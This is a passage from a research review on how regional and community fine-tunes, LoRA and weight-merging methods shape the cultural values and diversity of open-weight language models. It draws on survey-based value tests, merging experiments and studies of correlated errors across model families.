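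Applying cultural knowledge was harder still. On 29 questions about Indian etiquette from the NormAd test, Sarvam-M scored 35 percent, compared with 61 percent for its Mistral base model. In one question, a guest passes the salt with only her left hand, which many Indians consider disrespectful. The base model correctly answered that this was unacceptable, but Sarvam-M answered that it was fine.

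Agarwal and colleagues blame the training data. Airavata, Gajendra and another Indian model, Nanda, relied on instruction data machine-translated from English, with only small amounts of original Hindi, such as 6,000 WikiHow articles. A translated example can teach a model to write Hindi, but the example's situations and assumptions still come from the English original.

LoRA works with either raw text or example answers. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman and colleagues, 2024) is the standard early comparison of LoRA with training all the weights. It measured how much general ability models kept after training on code or mathematics, with higher scores meaning less forgetting.

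| Training | All weights | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining on code | 0.545 | 0.617 |
| Instruction tuning on code | 0.414 | 0.509 |
| Continued pretraining on mathematics | 0.613 | 0.616 |
| Instruction tuning on mathematics | 0.559 | 0.567 |

LoRA preserved much more of the model's earlier ability than full fine-tuning did after training on code, but hardly any more after training on mathematics. Lower-rank adapters caused less forgetting. Instruction tuning caused more forgetting than continued pretraining, so using fewer examples doesn't guarantee less forgetting.

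*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) compares models that fit the new task equally well and finds that LoRA still usually forgot less, which suggests that learning less isn't the only reason it forgets less. At high learning rates, though, it could forget more. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) reports that ordinary LoRA still substantially reduced the model's earlier abilities. Penalizing changes to the weights that mattered most for those abilities recovered about four percentage points.

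LoRA limits how much training changes a model, which can be a disadvantage when the model has a great deal to learn, as it does with a new language. LoRA suits a developer who wants to adjust the style or opinions of a model that already handles the language well.

### Early experiments on values

Before regional models were common, Feng and colleagues (2023) tested whether more pretraining could shift a model's values. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, they continued pretraining two older models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on left-leaning and right-leaning news and social media. The models' scores on a political test generally moved toward the leaning of the text, but most shifts were small.

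In *The Echoes of Multilinguality*, Choenni, Lauscher and Shutova (2024) studied mT5, a small multilingual model from Google. They trained it to fill in gaps in 2,000 or 10,000 sentences from the Bible, the Quran, Wikipedia or news articles. They then asked it to complete 237 statements based on the World Values Survey, in 13 languages. Each statement had two possible answers, such as "important" and "unimportant".

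Training on 2,000 sentences changed between 9 and 43 percent of answers when the sentences came from religious texts, and between 7 and 35 percent when they came from news or Wikipedia. The details don't support the conclusion that the Bible and the Quran gave the model religious values. Of the three news sources, Reuters, which Choenni and colleagues had chosen as politically neutral, tended to change the most answers. When training in different languages changed the same answer, fewer than 5 percent of the most influential sentences were translations of one another. The researchers suggest that the meaning of the text may not be the main cause of the changes.

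The changes sometimes brought the model closer to real survey answers, but not to those of any particular culture. In Tagalog, training on either religious text moved its answers closer to those of people in Germany, Pakistan, Serbia and Vietnam. The original model matched people's answers poorly everywhere, so training may have corrected some poor answers without making them reflect a consistent set of values. The training also used only a few thousand sentences, whereas a regional corpus contains billions of tokens.

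### Tests of regional models on value surveys

The Indian study is a more direct test of what regional projects offer their users. Agarwal and colleagues first asked each model ten questions from the World Values Survey and used its answers to place it on a map of countries. One axis of the map runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from survival to self-expression. With ordinary prompts, every Indian model was further from India than the United States was, so an average American's answers would have been a better guide to Indian values than those of any of these models.

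They also selected 94 questions from Pew's international surveys on which Indians and Americans gave clearly different answers. For each question, they compared the model's probabilities for the options with the share of people in each country who chose them. If d is the distance between two sets of answers, the model's tilt is

tilt = [ d(model, US) − d(model, India) ] / d(India, US)

A tilt of 1 means the model matches Indian opinion, −1 means it matches American opinion, and 0 means it is equally far from both. The researchers averaged results over different orders of the answer options, which reduces the ordering problem that affected Liu and colleagues' survey experiments.

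No model leaned significantly toward India. Sarvam-M had a tilt of −0.22, further toward the United States than the Mistral model it was built on. Telling the models to answer as an average Indian, or asking in Hindi, moved the average tilt by only 0.02 to 0.06.

One survey question was whether military rule would be a good way to govern. 53 percent of Indians said it would be somewhat or very good, and 63 percent of Americans said it would be very bad. Sarvam-M assigned "very bad" a probability of 98 percent. This counts as an American answer but is far more one-sided than American opinion. Some developers would also decline to make a model favor military rule, no matter how many survey respondents supported it.

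A writing experiment produced similar results without survey questions. In it, 115 Indians wrote short essays, some with suggestions from Sarvam-M or GPT-4o. When the subject was food or a public figure, 92 percent of Sarvam-M's first suggestions weren't Indian. For an essay about Indian Independence Day, it suggested a barbecue. Essays written with Sarvam-M were only slightly closer to those Indians wrote without AI (0.575 on a similarity scale) than essays written with GPT-4o were (0.559).

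Some of the problem may already exist in the base models. *Mind the Gap* (Shankar, S P and colleagues, 2026) compared global models, including versions of Llama, Mistral and Gemma, with public opinion in India, East Asia and Southeast Asia. The models generally matched opinion on broad social issues but misrepresented religious views, especially those of minorities. Prompts in local languages helped more than they had in the Indian study, but didn't remove the gap. A regional developer may therefore need to concentrate on religion and could leave many other subjects alone.

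### Whether a regional model is independent of its base

Regional projects sometimes present their models as independent. Latam-GPT's *LATAM GPT* says the project is creating the first foundation model made completely within Latin America. Araujo points out in *Local Knowledge at a Price* that the data collection and training were done in the region, but the weights started as Meta's. Latam-GPT also remains under Meta's license.

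The amount of new text roughly indicates how much a project can change the base model. LatamGPT's 297 billion tokens are about 2 percent of the roughly 15 trillion that Meta used for Llama 3. The 4.2 billion Basque tokens listed for HiTZ's *Latxa Llama 3.1 70B Instruct v2 FP8* are about 0.03 percent. The Galician model *Llama-3.1-Carballo* falls between them, with almost 20 billion tokens in five languages. As Swallow's gains show, newer text has more influence than these shares suggest because the model learns it last. But a small corpus contains little about most of the subjects on which the base model already has a default answer.

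Post-training can also undo a project's independence. SEA-LION v4.8 learned to answer requests partly by matching the probabilities of Nvidia's largest model. If local text had made SEA-LION more likely to express a Southeast Asian view that Nvidia's model rarely gives, this training would tend to make that view less likely again. AI Singapore's tests measure language, knowledge and safety, and don't show whether this happened. A project can avoid the problem by having local people write its instruction examples, but few projects can afford enough of them.

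Even pretraining a model locally may not prevent it from leaning toward American opinion. Krutrim-2, which Agarwal and colleagues believe an Indian company trained from scratch, also leaned significantly that way. They suspect that any model trained mostly on web text will reflect the outlook of the Western users who wrote much of it. If so, changing who trains the base model would make little difference unless the data changed too.

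These tests don't settle how continued pretraining affects values when the corpus is large and local people wrote most of it. The Indian comparisons mainly involved SFT, often on translated data, and the earlier experiments used small models and little text. To isolate the effect, researchers could take a base model before and after continued pretraining, give both versions the same post-training and compare their answers to the World Values Survey. AI Singapore has released the SEA-LION v4.8 base models needed for this, although their training text was mostly instructions and reasoning problems. LatamGPT, whose corpus includes court records and schoolbooks, would make a better test, but CENIA hadn't released the pre-SFT version when Araujo evaluated the model.

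## What merging models can and cannot add

Volunteers train models and also merge them by combining their weights arithmetically, mostly to pool skills. Whether merging can also combine outlooks depends partly on how the arithmetic handles weights that two models have changed in different directions.

### Task vectors and merging formulas

Most methods use the task vector, which is a fine-tuned model's weights minus those of its base:

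τ = θ_tuned − θ_base

θ is the full list of a model's weights. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) describes adding task vectors together to combine skills and subtracting a task vector to remove a skill. Five merging methods are common.

- Averaging takes the mean of n models' weights: θ = (θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θₙ) / n.
- Task arithmetic adds the task vectors to the base: θ = θ_base + λ × (τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τₙ). The setting λ controls the size of the total change, and λ = 1/n gives the same result as averaging.
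- SLERP, or spherical linear interpolation, blends two models along an arc instead of a straight line: θ = [sin((1 − t)ω) × θ_A + sin(tω) × θ_B] / sin ω. The angle between the two lists of weights is ω, and t sets how far the result lies from A toward B.
- TIES sets the smallest changes in each task vector to zero. For each weight, it then adds up the remaining changes, takes the sign of the total and averages only the changes with that sign: θ = θ_base + λ × (mean of the matching changes).
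- DARE sets each change to zero at random with probability p and divides the others by 1 − p: τ′ = (1 − m) × τ / (1 − p), where m is 1 for a dropped change and 0 otherwise. The division keeps the expected change the same. Task arithmetic or TIES then combines the thinned task vectors.

Volunteers and researchers often run these methods in MergeKit, a toolkit that Goddard and colleagues described in 2024.

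### A worked example with two weights

Suppose a base model has only two weights, 0.50 and −0.20. Fine-tuning changes them to 0.62 and −0.20 in model A, and to 0.46 and −0.05 in model B. The task vectors, which are the differences from the base weights, are (+0.12, 0) for A and (−0.04, +0.15) for B. Fine-tuning therefore moved the first weight in opposite directions and changed the second only in B.

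| Method | First weight | Second weight |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 0.54 | −0.125 |
| SLERP, halfway | 0.543 | −0.126 |
| Task arithmetic, λ = 1 | 0.58 | −0.05 |
| TIES, λ = 1, nothing trimmed | 0.62 | −0.05 |

DARE drops changes at random, so its result varies. With p = 0.5 and task arithmetic, the first weight is equally likely to be 0.42, 0.50, 0.66 or 0.74. These values average 0.58, the same as the result of task arithmetic alone.

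For the first weight, the two changes add up to +0.08, so TIES uses the positive sign, discards B's −0.04 and keeps A's value. When two changes conflict, this rule discards the smaller one. With more models, several small changes can together override a large one. If four models each lowered the first weight by 0.04, their total of 0.16 would exceed A's increase of 0.12, and TIES would discard A's change. Averaging keeps every change but shrinks it, so a change that only one of ten models made is reduced to a tenth of its size.

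Descriptions of TIES differ on the last step. Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, divide by the total number of models instead of the number with the matching sign. That would give (0.56, −0.125) here, but B's smaller change disappears either way.

A stance on immigration depends on many weights that also affect grammar, tone and unrelated facts, so a conflict between two models' weights need not reflect a conflict between their opinions. Training examples that differ in style may move a weight in opposite directions even when both models hold the same view. Two models with opposite views may have changed mostly different weights, in which case TIES would keep both sets of changes.

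*The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026) tested whether bad merges between models could be predicted from their weights, using 39 pairs of adapters, some of which had learned contradictory ways of answering the same prompts. The more often two parents gave different answers before merging, the more accuracy the merge tended to lose (a correlation of 0.45). This drop in accuracy had no detectable relationship with either the angle or the distance between the parents' weight changes.

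*Model soups need only one ingredient* (2026) found that, across 2,415 pairs of image classifiers, merging helped when the two models' weight changes pointed in similar directions. However, all 70 classifiers had learned the same task with different training settings, so the study didn't test models with contradictory goals.

### Why the parents need a common base

Averaging makes sense only if the same position in two models' matrices does roughly the same job. Models from one base usually meet this condition because fine-tuning leaves most of the base's internal organization in place. To test it, researchers move in a straight line from one model's weights to the other's:

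θ(t) = (1 − t) × θ_A + t × θ_B

Two models have linear mode connectivity if the error stays low at every point on the straight line between their weights. A large rise in error along that line is called a barrier. Averaging the weights gives the midpoint of the line, so a barrier usually means the average will be worse than the two original models. According to the survey *Model Merging in LLMs, MLLMs, and Beyond* (2024), separate fine-tunes of one pretrained model typically have linear mode connectivity.

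The internal units of separately pretrained models usually don't correspond, even if the models' matrices have the same dimensions. Pretraining starts from random numbers, and a network works equally well with its internal units in a different order. Unit 12 in one model may do the job of unit 3,000 in another, and averaging the two models then mixes unrelated functions.

Git Re-Basin and similar methods reorder one model's units to match the other's before averaging the two. Gilestro tried this, along with rescaling the units, on small image classifiers that had learned the same task from different random weights. The barrier fell from 0.04 to 0.001, but for classifiers that had learned conflicting labels, it fell only from 0.502 to 0.497.

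Reordering is harder with several models. *Model Merging* (2026) shows that matching model A to B, B to C and C back to A may not return the original A, and proposes a method that avoids this. *Merging in a Bottle* (2024) concluded that no method could reliably merge models with different starting weights and different tasks. *Can Heterogeneous Language Models Be Fused?* (2026) notes that established methods still mostly assume a shared base or compatible matrices.

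Models of different widths or depths don't have weights in matching positions. *Five Architectures, One Shared Space Cross-Model Representational Alignment Without Weight Merging* (2026) therefore compares the internal activity of five such models to see whether it can guide which model should answer a request. This approach uses the models side by side without combining their weights. A volunteer who wants to combine a Qwen derivative with a Llama derivative would normally have to use them side by side too, or train one on the other's output.

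Even models trained from the same base may become incompatible. *Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion* (2025) warns that merging becomes impractical when extensive training takes models far from their base, but it's unclear how far is too far. When Gilestro trained adapters on different tasks for 12 passes over the data instead of one, the accuracy of their merges rose from 0.76 to 0.95. AI Singapore merged its SEA-LION v4.8 models with Nvidia's after as much as 150 billion tokens of continued pretraining.

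### What merges gain on benchmarks

Hitit and colleagues tested the kind of merging that volunteers can do with models they find online. They took 12 public fine-tunes of each of four bases (Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 4B and Qwen3 8B), merged random selections of them and evaluated the merged models on 16 standard benchmarks. Besides task arithmetic and TIES, they tried Model Stock, which pulls the average back toward the base, and TSV-Merge and Iso-C, which adjust the main directions of change within each weight matrix. The table gives the average gain over the base in percentage points.

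| Method | Merging 2 models | Merging 12 models |
|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | −0.02 | +1.02 |
| Model Stock | +0.02 | +0.13 |
| TIES | +0.11 | +0.13 |
| TSV-Merge | −1.41 | −2.36 |
| Iso-C | −0.47 | −5.36 |

Only task arithmetic, the oldest and simplest of these methods, gave a consistent gain, and it was small. TIES did worse partly because of its settings. The team kept only the largest 10 percent of changes and set λ to 0.1, compared with 1 for task arithmetic, so the TIES merges stayed close to the base.

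When merging 12 models, task arithmetic also beat the best single fine-tune on three of the four bases. The best fine-tune was easy to beat on both Qwen bases, where it scored below the base, perhaps partly because the tests didn't use the chat format that many fine-tunes are designed for. The best fine-tune of Llama 3.1 8B scored 59.0, compared with 56.9 for its base, and no merge of four or more models matched that fine-tune.

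Merges gain more when each parent has a separate skill. Gilestro trained three adapters for one Qwen2.5 model, on list puzzles, string puzzles and arithmetic. With the 7-billion-parameter version, merging them raised overall accuracy to 0.87, from 0.81 for the best single adapter. On deliberately harder tasks, averaging the adapters only matched the best one, at 0.41. Sending each question to the adapter trained for it scored higher, at 0.50, because averaging had diluted the skills that only one adapter had.

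Careless merging can damage a model. In *Audit Before You Merge* (2026), merging four adapters for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct one after another lowered the score on school mathematics from 70.7 to 60.3 percent and on programming from 62.8 to 44.5 percent. Task arithmetic and TIES, with suitable settings, kept the mathematics score close to the original. When one of the adapters was defective, the loss in mathematics from one-by-one merging roughly doubled, to 21.7 points. In *Souper-Model* (2025), simple averaging of well-chosen models gave steadier results than TIES and DARE, which caused severe losses in tool use.

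Developers also commonly merge a fine-tuned model with the model it was trained from. *Luth* (2025) reports doing this with small Qwen3 models fine-tuned in French, in one case giving the fine-tuned version 70 percent of the weight. The aim was to keep the gain in French without losing ability in other languages. Such a merge undoes part of the fine-tuning, so it might also weaken any opinions the developer had trained the model to hold.

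### Evolutionary and repeated merging

The best settings differ from one merge to the next. In 2024, Akiba and colleagues proposed finding them by evolutionary search, in which a program creates many merges with different settings, tests them, keeps the best and varies their settings in the next round.

*Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion* describes a later method of this kind, M2N2, and tests it on image generators. Given Japanese prompts and their English translations, the merged model produced pairs of images with an average similarity of 0.787, compared with 0.701 for the best of the four existing models tested. The search found a better combination of abilities that the parent models already had.

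Repeated merging can also make models more alike. Gilestro cites research in which a pool of models stopped improving after several generations because its members had become too similar. In Gilestro's own experiment, three lines of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model learned a new skill in each of six generations. Lines that never merged ended with an accuracy of 0.80, while those that had to merge with another line every generation kept up at first but then fell from 0.65 to 0.27.

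Merging each line with its own ancestor from three generations earlier gave 0.66, and rejecting any merge that lowered a line's score gave 0.79. Volunteers who test each merge before building on it could avoid much of the damage. However, the experiment used one small base model and only three training runs per condition, and it measured skills, not opinions.

### Experiments with personality and moral priorities

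Some researchers have hoped to use merging to help models represent diverse opinions and cultures. *Rewarded soups* (2023) blended the weights of models trained on different reward signals, with the stated hope of helping AI handle diverse opinions. *Cultural Palette* (2024) combined models for whole continents to try to represent individual countries. Later experiments have measured personality traits and moral priorities more directly.

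Sun, Baek and Kim (2025), in *Personality Vector*, trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to be high or low in each of the Big Five personality traits, such as agreeableness. They then added the resulting task vectors to the original model at different strengths. The resulting models' agreeableness scores ranged from 1.1 to 4.9 on a personality questionnaire scored from 1 to 5.

Combining all five traits was less precise. The average correlation between the intended and measured strength of a trait was 0.58 with task arithmetic and 0.65 with DARE added, compared with 0.83 when the personality was described in the prompt. The merged models also followed instructions less well when the strengths of the five vectors added up to more than 2. Each merge used either the high or the low version of a trait, so the experiment didn't test merging models with opposite traits.

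In *Geometry of Values*, Agarwal and Choudhury (2026) studied something closer to moral disagreement. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on dilemmas that each set two of three values (honesty, justice and autonomy) against each other. They then tried to reverse the priorities of a model that put honesty above justice, without retraining it.

Subtracting the whole task vector from the base produced garbage, because this also removed the model's ability to answer in the right format. Agarwal and Choudhury estimated that ability by averaging the task vectors of two models with opposite priorities on another pair of values, so that the priorities would largely cancel. They kept this shared part and reversed the rest:

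θ_reversed = θ_base + γ₁ × τ_format − γ₂ × τ_preference

The settings γ₁ and γ₂ control the size of each part. The reversed models with 1 billion parameters kept at least 80 percent of the accuracy of direct fine-tuning, and those with 3 billion kept at least 85 percent.

A model that puts honesty above justice and justice above autonomy should also put honesty above autonomy, but adding the task vectors for the first two priorities gave nearly random answers. The models only had to answer "A" or "B", mostly on dilemmas written by GPT-4o, so a reversed choice is weak evidence that a model would reason differently in a long reply.

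None of these experiments averages two models with opposed opinions and measures the merged model's stance. In the simplest case, the two fine-tunes make exactly opposite changes to the base model (τ_B = −τ_A), so averaging them restores the base model and the company's original defaults. Real fine-tunes aren't exact opposites, so the merged model's answers might favor one side, be neutral or be inconsistent.

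One of Gilestro's experiments suggests that merging models with opposite tendencies may work poorly. Two adapters learned to sort lists in opposite directions when the question didn't specify one. On these questions, their merge scored 0.02, 0.12 and 0.16 in three runs, compared with 0.23 to 0.25 for either parent. This result may not apply to political views, because a model can give a neutral answer about immigration, while a list has no neutral order. Merging Liu and colleagues' pairs of Llama models, which share a base but favor opposite political parties, would be a good direct test.

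### Merges add no pretraining of their own

All these methods calculate the new weights from a base and its descendants. They can produce a combination of skills that no parent had, such as good performance on three kinds of puzzle, but they don't expose the model to any new text. A merge may pass on some of what a parent learned from continued pretraining in Basque, but changing λ or choosing TIES over DARE won't supply knowledge of Basque inheritance customs if no parent has it.

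Merging can recover some variety that post-training suppressed. *Controlling the Diversity-Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models* (2026) merged Llama 2 and Qwen 2.5 base models with their aligned versions. In almost all settings, the merged models' answers varied more in meaning than the aligned models' answers. The paper measured variety in wording and meaning, not in political or moral stance, and much of the recovered variety was already in the base models.

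A merge of a Catholic fine-tune of Qwen and a socialist one might take stances from both, but on subjects that neither fine-tune covered, it would probably keep Qwen's defaults, as both parents do.

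## Whether many fine-tunes amount to many viewpoints

Fine-tuning can give two models from the same base opposite opinions, but most community developers seem to have other aims, such as adding a language, a skill or a style of conversation. Models from different companies are also more alike than their number suggests. A site with hundreds of thousands of derivatives may therefore offer fairly few viewpoints.

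### What community fine-tunes are for

Hugging Face's public records don't sort models by purpose. According to *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a record includes a model's name, creation date, likes, downloads, software library, tags and task, such as text generation. Over 75 percent of the models that list a language list English. Uploaders can tag a model as medical or for role-play, but tagging is optional, so counting tags would miss many such models.

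The available evidence suggests that most fine-tunes serve practical purposes. Hugging Face reports in its spring review that people widely use models with a few billion parameters for coding and reasoning, and that medical papers are influential among the papers released with new models or datasets. Adapting models to particular languages is another common aim, as the regional projects show.

Some developers remove a model's trained refusals. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts 3,471 original such models published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026. Removing refusals doesn't in itself give a model a new viewpoint. A model that once declined to discuss abortion may instead answer with the stance its base model already leaned toward.

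Fine-tuning for one purpose can also change behavior the developer wasn't thinking about. *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity* (2024) compares popular community versions of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, including one for Chinese and one for German, with Meta's original. It finds that fine-tuning can affect how often a model produces toxic text, in ways users can't easily predict. Such side effects make models different without giving users a viewpoint they can choose.

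Downloads go mainly to general-purpose models. Longpre and colleagues list the ten most downloaded models created between August 2024 and August 2025. The language models on the list are either DeepSeek's own models or converted copies of small Llama and Qwen instruct models.

Most other models get very little attention. In *Learning From the Best*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected records for 2.67 million public models in February 2026. Of the 967,002 that were at least about six months old and at least 300 MiB in size, only 66,909, or 7 percent, had two or more likes. The size limit probably excluded many adapters, so this percentage is weak evidence about them. Likes are also a rough measure of how much a model is used, since their correlation with monthly downloads was only 0.36.

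Within this smaller group, the most downloaded models tended to have longer descriptions and more code examples. Wu and colleagues trained a classifier on 31 such features, none of which concerned a model's opinions, and it ranked a popular model above an unpopular one about 86 percent of the time. This suggests that a group with an unusual viewpoint and a bare model page will have trouble finding an audience. It doesn't show that a longer description attracts users, since popular developers may simply write better documentation.

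### Models built to express a viewpoint

Rozado used supervised fine-tuning to make politically slanted models, including RightWingGPT and LeftWingGPT, both built on OpenAI models. On political tests, each scored on the side its name suggests. Neither is an open-weight derivative, because OpenAI kept the weights. The tests also used fixed answer options, so they don't show how differently the two models would respond to an ordinary request for advice.

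Developers can give a religious assistant a viewpoint without changing the model's weights. Magisterium AI, a Catholic service, finds relevant passages in Church documents and has a language model answer from them. This keeps answers close to approved teaching when the documents address the question, but otherwise the underlying model has to rely on its training.

Perplexity's R1 1776 is a viewpoint model in a narrower sense, since its makers wanted to remove one government's positions, not promote a worldview. A study of Llama by researchers at Meta provides the best evidence of how far developers can deliberately change an open-weight base model's outlook.

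### Comparing 21 models with 15,000 people

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers people want with the answers models give. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The researchers wrote 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel recommendations or writing help. For each prompt they prepared three answers, one at each end of a value dimension and one balanced between them. For 20 of the prompts, each participant chose among these three answers and a standard reply from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct.

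The main analysis used the same two World Values Survey dimensions as the Indian study. A traditional or survival answer scored 0, a balanced one 0.5, and a secular or self-expression one 1. The researchers then had 21 models write their own answers to the same prompts, and GPT-4o judged where each answer fell.

People's scores varied widely in all five countries. The models' English answers fell almost entirely on the secular and self-expression side, in an area that contained only 41 percent of people's scores. Answers in French, Italian and Portuguese leaned the same way but less strongly, and some models' Hindi answers moved toward traditional and survival values.

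The study probably overstates how much more people vary than models do. Each person saw only about 14 prompts on the two dimensions, so chance accounts for some of the spread in people's scores. People also chose from answers that the researchers had written to be far apart, while the models wrote freely. But neither point explains why all 21 models leaned in the same direction.

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the models could give other kinds of answers. When they sampled four replies separately from the same model, at least one expressed traditional values in only 15 percent of cases, and at least one expressed survival values in 30 percent. When they instead asked a model to write four replies together "that represent diverse values", the figures rose to 60 and 53 percent, although the instruction didn't name any particular values.

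The same instruction improved fine-tuning. The researchers used SFT, DPO and GRPO to move Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B toward each end of the two dimensions. A judge model chose the training answers that best matched the target value, then compared the fine-tuned model's answers with the original's. When the training answers were sampled separately, the fine-tuned models won little more than half of these comparisons, even if the training answers came from 21 different models. They won about 70 to 90 percent when trained on varied answers from Llama 3.3 70B alone.

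Llama can therefore be fine-tuned toward either traditional or secular values, and one model prompted for variety was a better source of training data than 21 models left to their defaults. However, the judge that selected the training answers also scored the results. On a hand-labeled set, it was right 86 percent of the time about traditional and secular values and 78 percent of the time about survival and self-expression. The fine-tuned models may have learned to express what the judge classifies as traditional values, which people who hold such values might not recognize as their own.

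Zhang and colleagues used this method to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the five countries. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, compared with 1 percent in PRISM. The dataset gives volunteers a much better record of what different people prefer. But people only chose between answers written by models, so the dataset can't record a preference for a view that no model expressed.

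### Similar answers to open-ended prompts

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) looked for sameness in models' creative and other open-ended writing. The researchers tested more than 70 models, sampling 50 answers per model to each of 100 prompts from real chatbot conversations, and reported detailed results for 25 models. They used an embedding model to turn each answer into a list of numbers, then measured the similarity of two answers by the cosine of the angle between their lists. Identical answers score 1.

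In 79 percent of model-prompt combinations, a single model's answers had an average similarity above 0.8. Average similarity between pairs of different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3's answers were about as similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-4o (0.81) as to those of Alibaba's Qwen-Max (0.82). When asked for a motto about success and wealth, two Qwen models produced exactly the same sentence.

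Answers to different prompts scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Some of the gap between those scores and 0.8 is to be expected, because two answers to the same prompt share a subject and much of their vocabulary whatever they say about it. Jiang and colleagues note that the lower figure is only a guide to the scale.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) sought a fairer comparison by pairing answers that responded to the same prompt with different ideas. The answers came from 43 models and were shared by Jiang and colleagues. Half of the pairs scored above about 0.7, and 20 to 32 percent scored above 0.8, depending on how the researchers identified different ideas. The lowest averages for pairs of models in *Artificial Hivemind* are therefore close to the score expected for two different ideas.

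A smaller effect remains. In one of Jiang and colleagues' tests, 61 percent of answer pairs had a similarity above 0.8, two to three times the rate for answers with different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues also found heavy repetition in the original study's best-known example, a request for a metaphor about time. Fifteen newer models compared time to a river in 80.5 percent of their answers, and the original models did so in 90.2 percent. But time was among the least varied of the 12 topics Schaeffer and colleagues tried, and people have compared time to a river for thousands of years. Neither study measured how varied people's answers to the prompts would be.

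When Schaeffer and colleagues asked models for unexpected imagery or told them to avoid the obvious choice, the most common idea fell from 48 percent to about 35 percent of the answers that a labeling model could classify, but the number of distinct ideas didn't increase significantly. None of this directly measures moral or political opinion, and two models could use the same metaphor and disagree about euthanasia. The repetition matters more for requests such as a wedding speech or a eulogy, where a model's choice of theme can carry assumptions about family or faith.

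### Resemblance within and between families

Models from the same family resemble each other more, at least in their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examines multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. Hugging Face's covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, and Stanford's Helm covered 71 models and 14,042 questions. The study compared each pair of models only on questions both got wrong, so two models wouldn't count as similar just because both answered correctly.

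On the Hugging Face leaderboard, pairs of models gave the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for random guessing. On Helm, they did so 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random guessing. The next table shows how many percentage points each of three factors added to agreement on wrong answers. The last row adds up the effects for a pair whose models are both one standard deviation more accurate than average.

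| Factor | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Same company | +6.6 | +2.2 |
| Same architecture | +7.6 | Not measured |
| Both models more accurate | +5.0 | +13.5 |

Kim and colleagues emphasize that accurate models make similar mistakes even when different companies built them. The Helm results strongly support this. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, however, sharing a company or an architecture mattered more than higher accuracy. Architecture is also only a rough sign of ancestry, since a company can copy Llama's design and train its own weights from scratch.

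Closely related models can be far more alike than these averages suggest. Two Llama instruct models, one of which added vision to an earlier text model, gave the same answer to 97 percent of the questions they both got wrong. But a Google model and one from the company Writer did so 99.9 percent of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. Models released under different names are therefore not necessarily independent.

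Mistakes on knowledge tests aren't values, and the evidence on values is thinner and mostly indirect. One example is the finding that some cognitive biases still depend on the base model after fine-tuning. Kim and colleagues also cite Wenger and Kenett, who found that different models' answers to creative tasks were much more alike than different people's answers. *Artificial Hivemind* lacks this comparison with humans.

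### How many independent models a thousand fine-tunes are worth

Statisticians have a simple way to discount answers that tend to agree. Suppose n models each answer a question with a number, such as support for a policy on a scale from 0 to 10. Their answers have the same variance σ², and any two of them have a correlation of ρ. The variance of their average is

σ² × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

The average of m independent answers would have a variance of σ² / m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of models:

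m = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

| Correlation ρ | Effective number, 10 models | Effective number, 1,000 models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 91 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The effective number of models can't exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between them, however many models there are. If ρ is 0.5, going from 10 models to 1,000 raises the effective number only from 1.8 to 2.0.

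More families help only if they differ enough from each other. Suppose the correlation is 0.5 within a family and 0.3 between families. A thousand models split evenly among five families would then have an effective number of 2.9, compared with 2.0 if they all came from one family. If the correlation between families were 0.1, the effective number would be 5.5. These correlations are invented for the example, and the studies' agreement rates and cosine similarities can't be used in the formula instead.

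Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each of 20 firms used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If the firms had ranked applicants independently, only 0.75²⁰, or 0.3 percent, of applicants would have got no interviews. In the simulation about 20 percent got none, which is what five or six independent rankings would produce. Some of these applicants were presumably poor candidates whom careful human recruiters would also have rejected.

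*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3 percent, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. Shared mistakes limited the vote's accuracy, though including weaker models would also have pulled it below that of the best one.

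The formula measures how much information an average contains, so it is a poor count of viewpoints. If 990 models always agree with each other and ten always take the opposite position, the effective number is 1.04, yet a user can choose between two opposed views. Correlation is also unaffected by a constant difference. Two models have a correlation of 1 even if one is three points more conservative than the other on every question.

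A single value of ρ also hides differences between subjects. Liu and colleagues trained pairs of Llama models to favor opposite political parties, so the paired models' answers would tend to be negatively correlated on the questions in the training data. The same models might agree almost completely about how to comfort a grieving friend. A thousand fine-tunes of one base could provide both sides of the abortion debate but only about as many viewpoints as a single model on most other subjects.

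### The case for a single base

A community may not need its own base model if it can cheaply change the opinions of an existing one. An SFT run on political opinions costs about two dollars in chip time, and DPO moved Llama to either side of the abortion debate. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, varied answers from one Llama model made better training data than ordinary answers from 21 models. On this view, fine-tuners need good examples of what people believe, and sharing a base model is not a problem.

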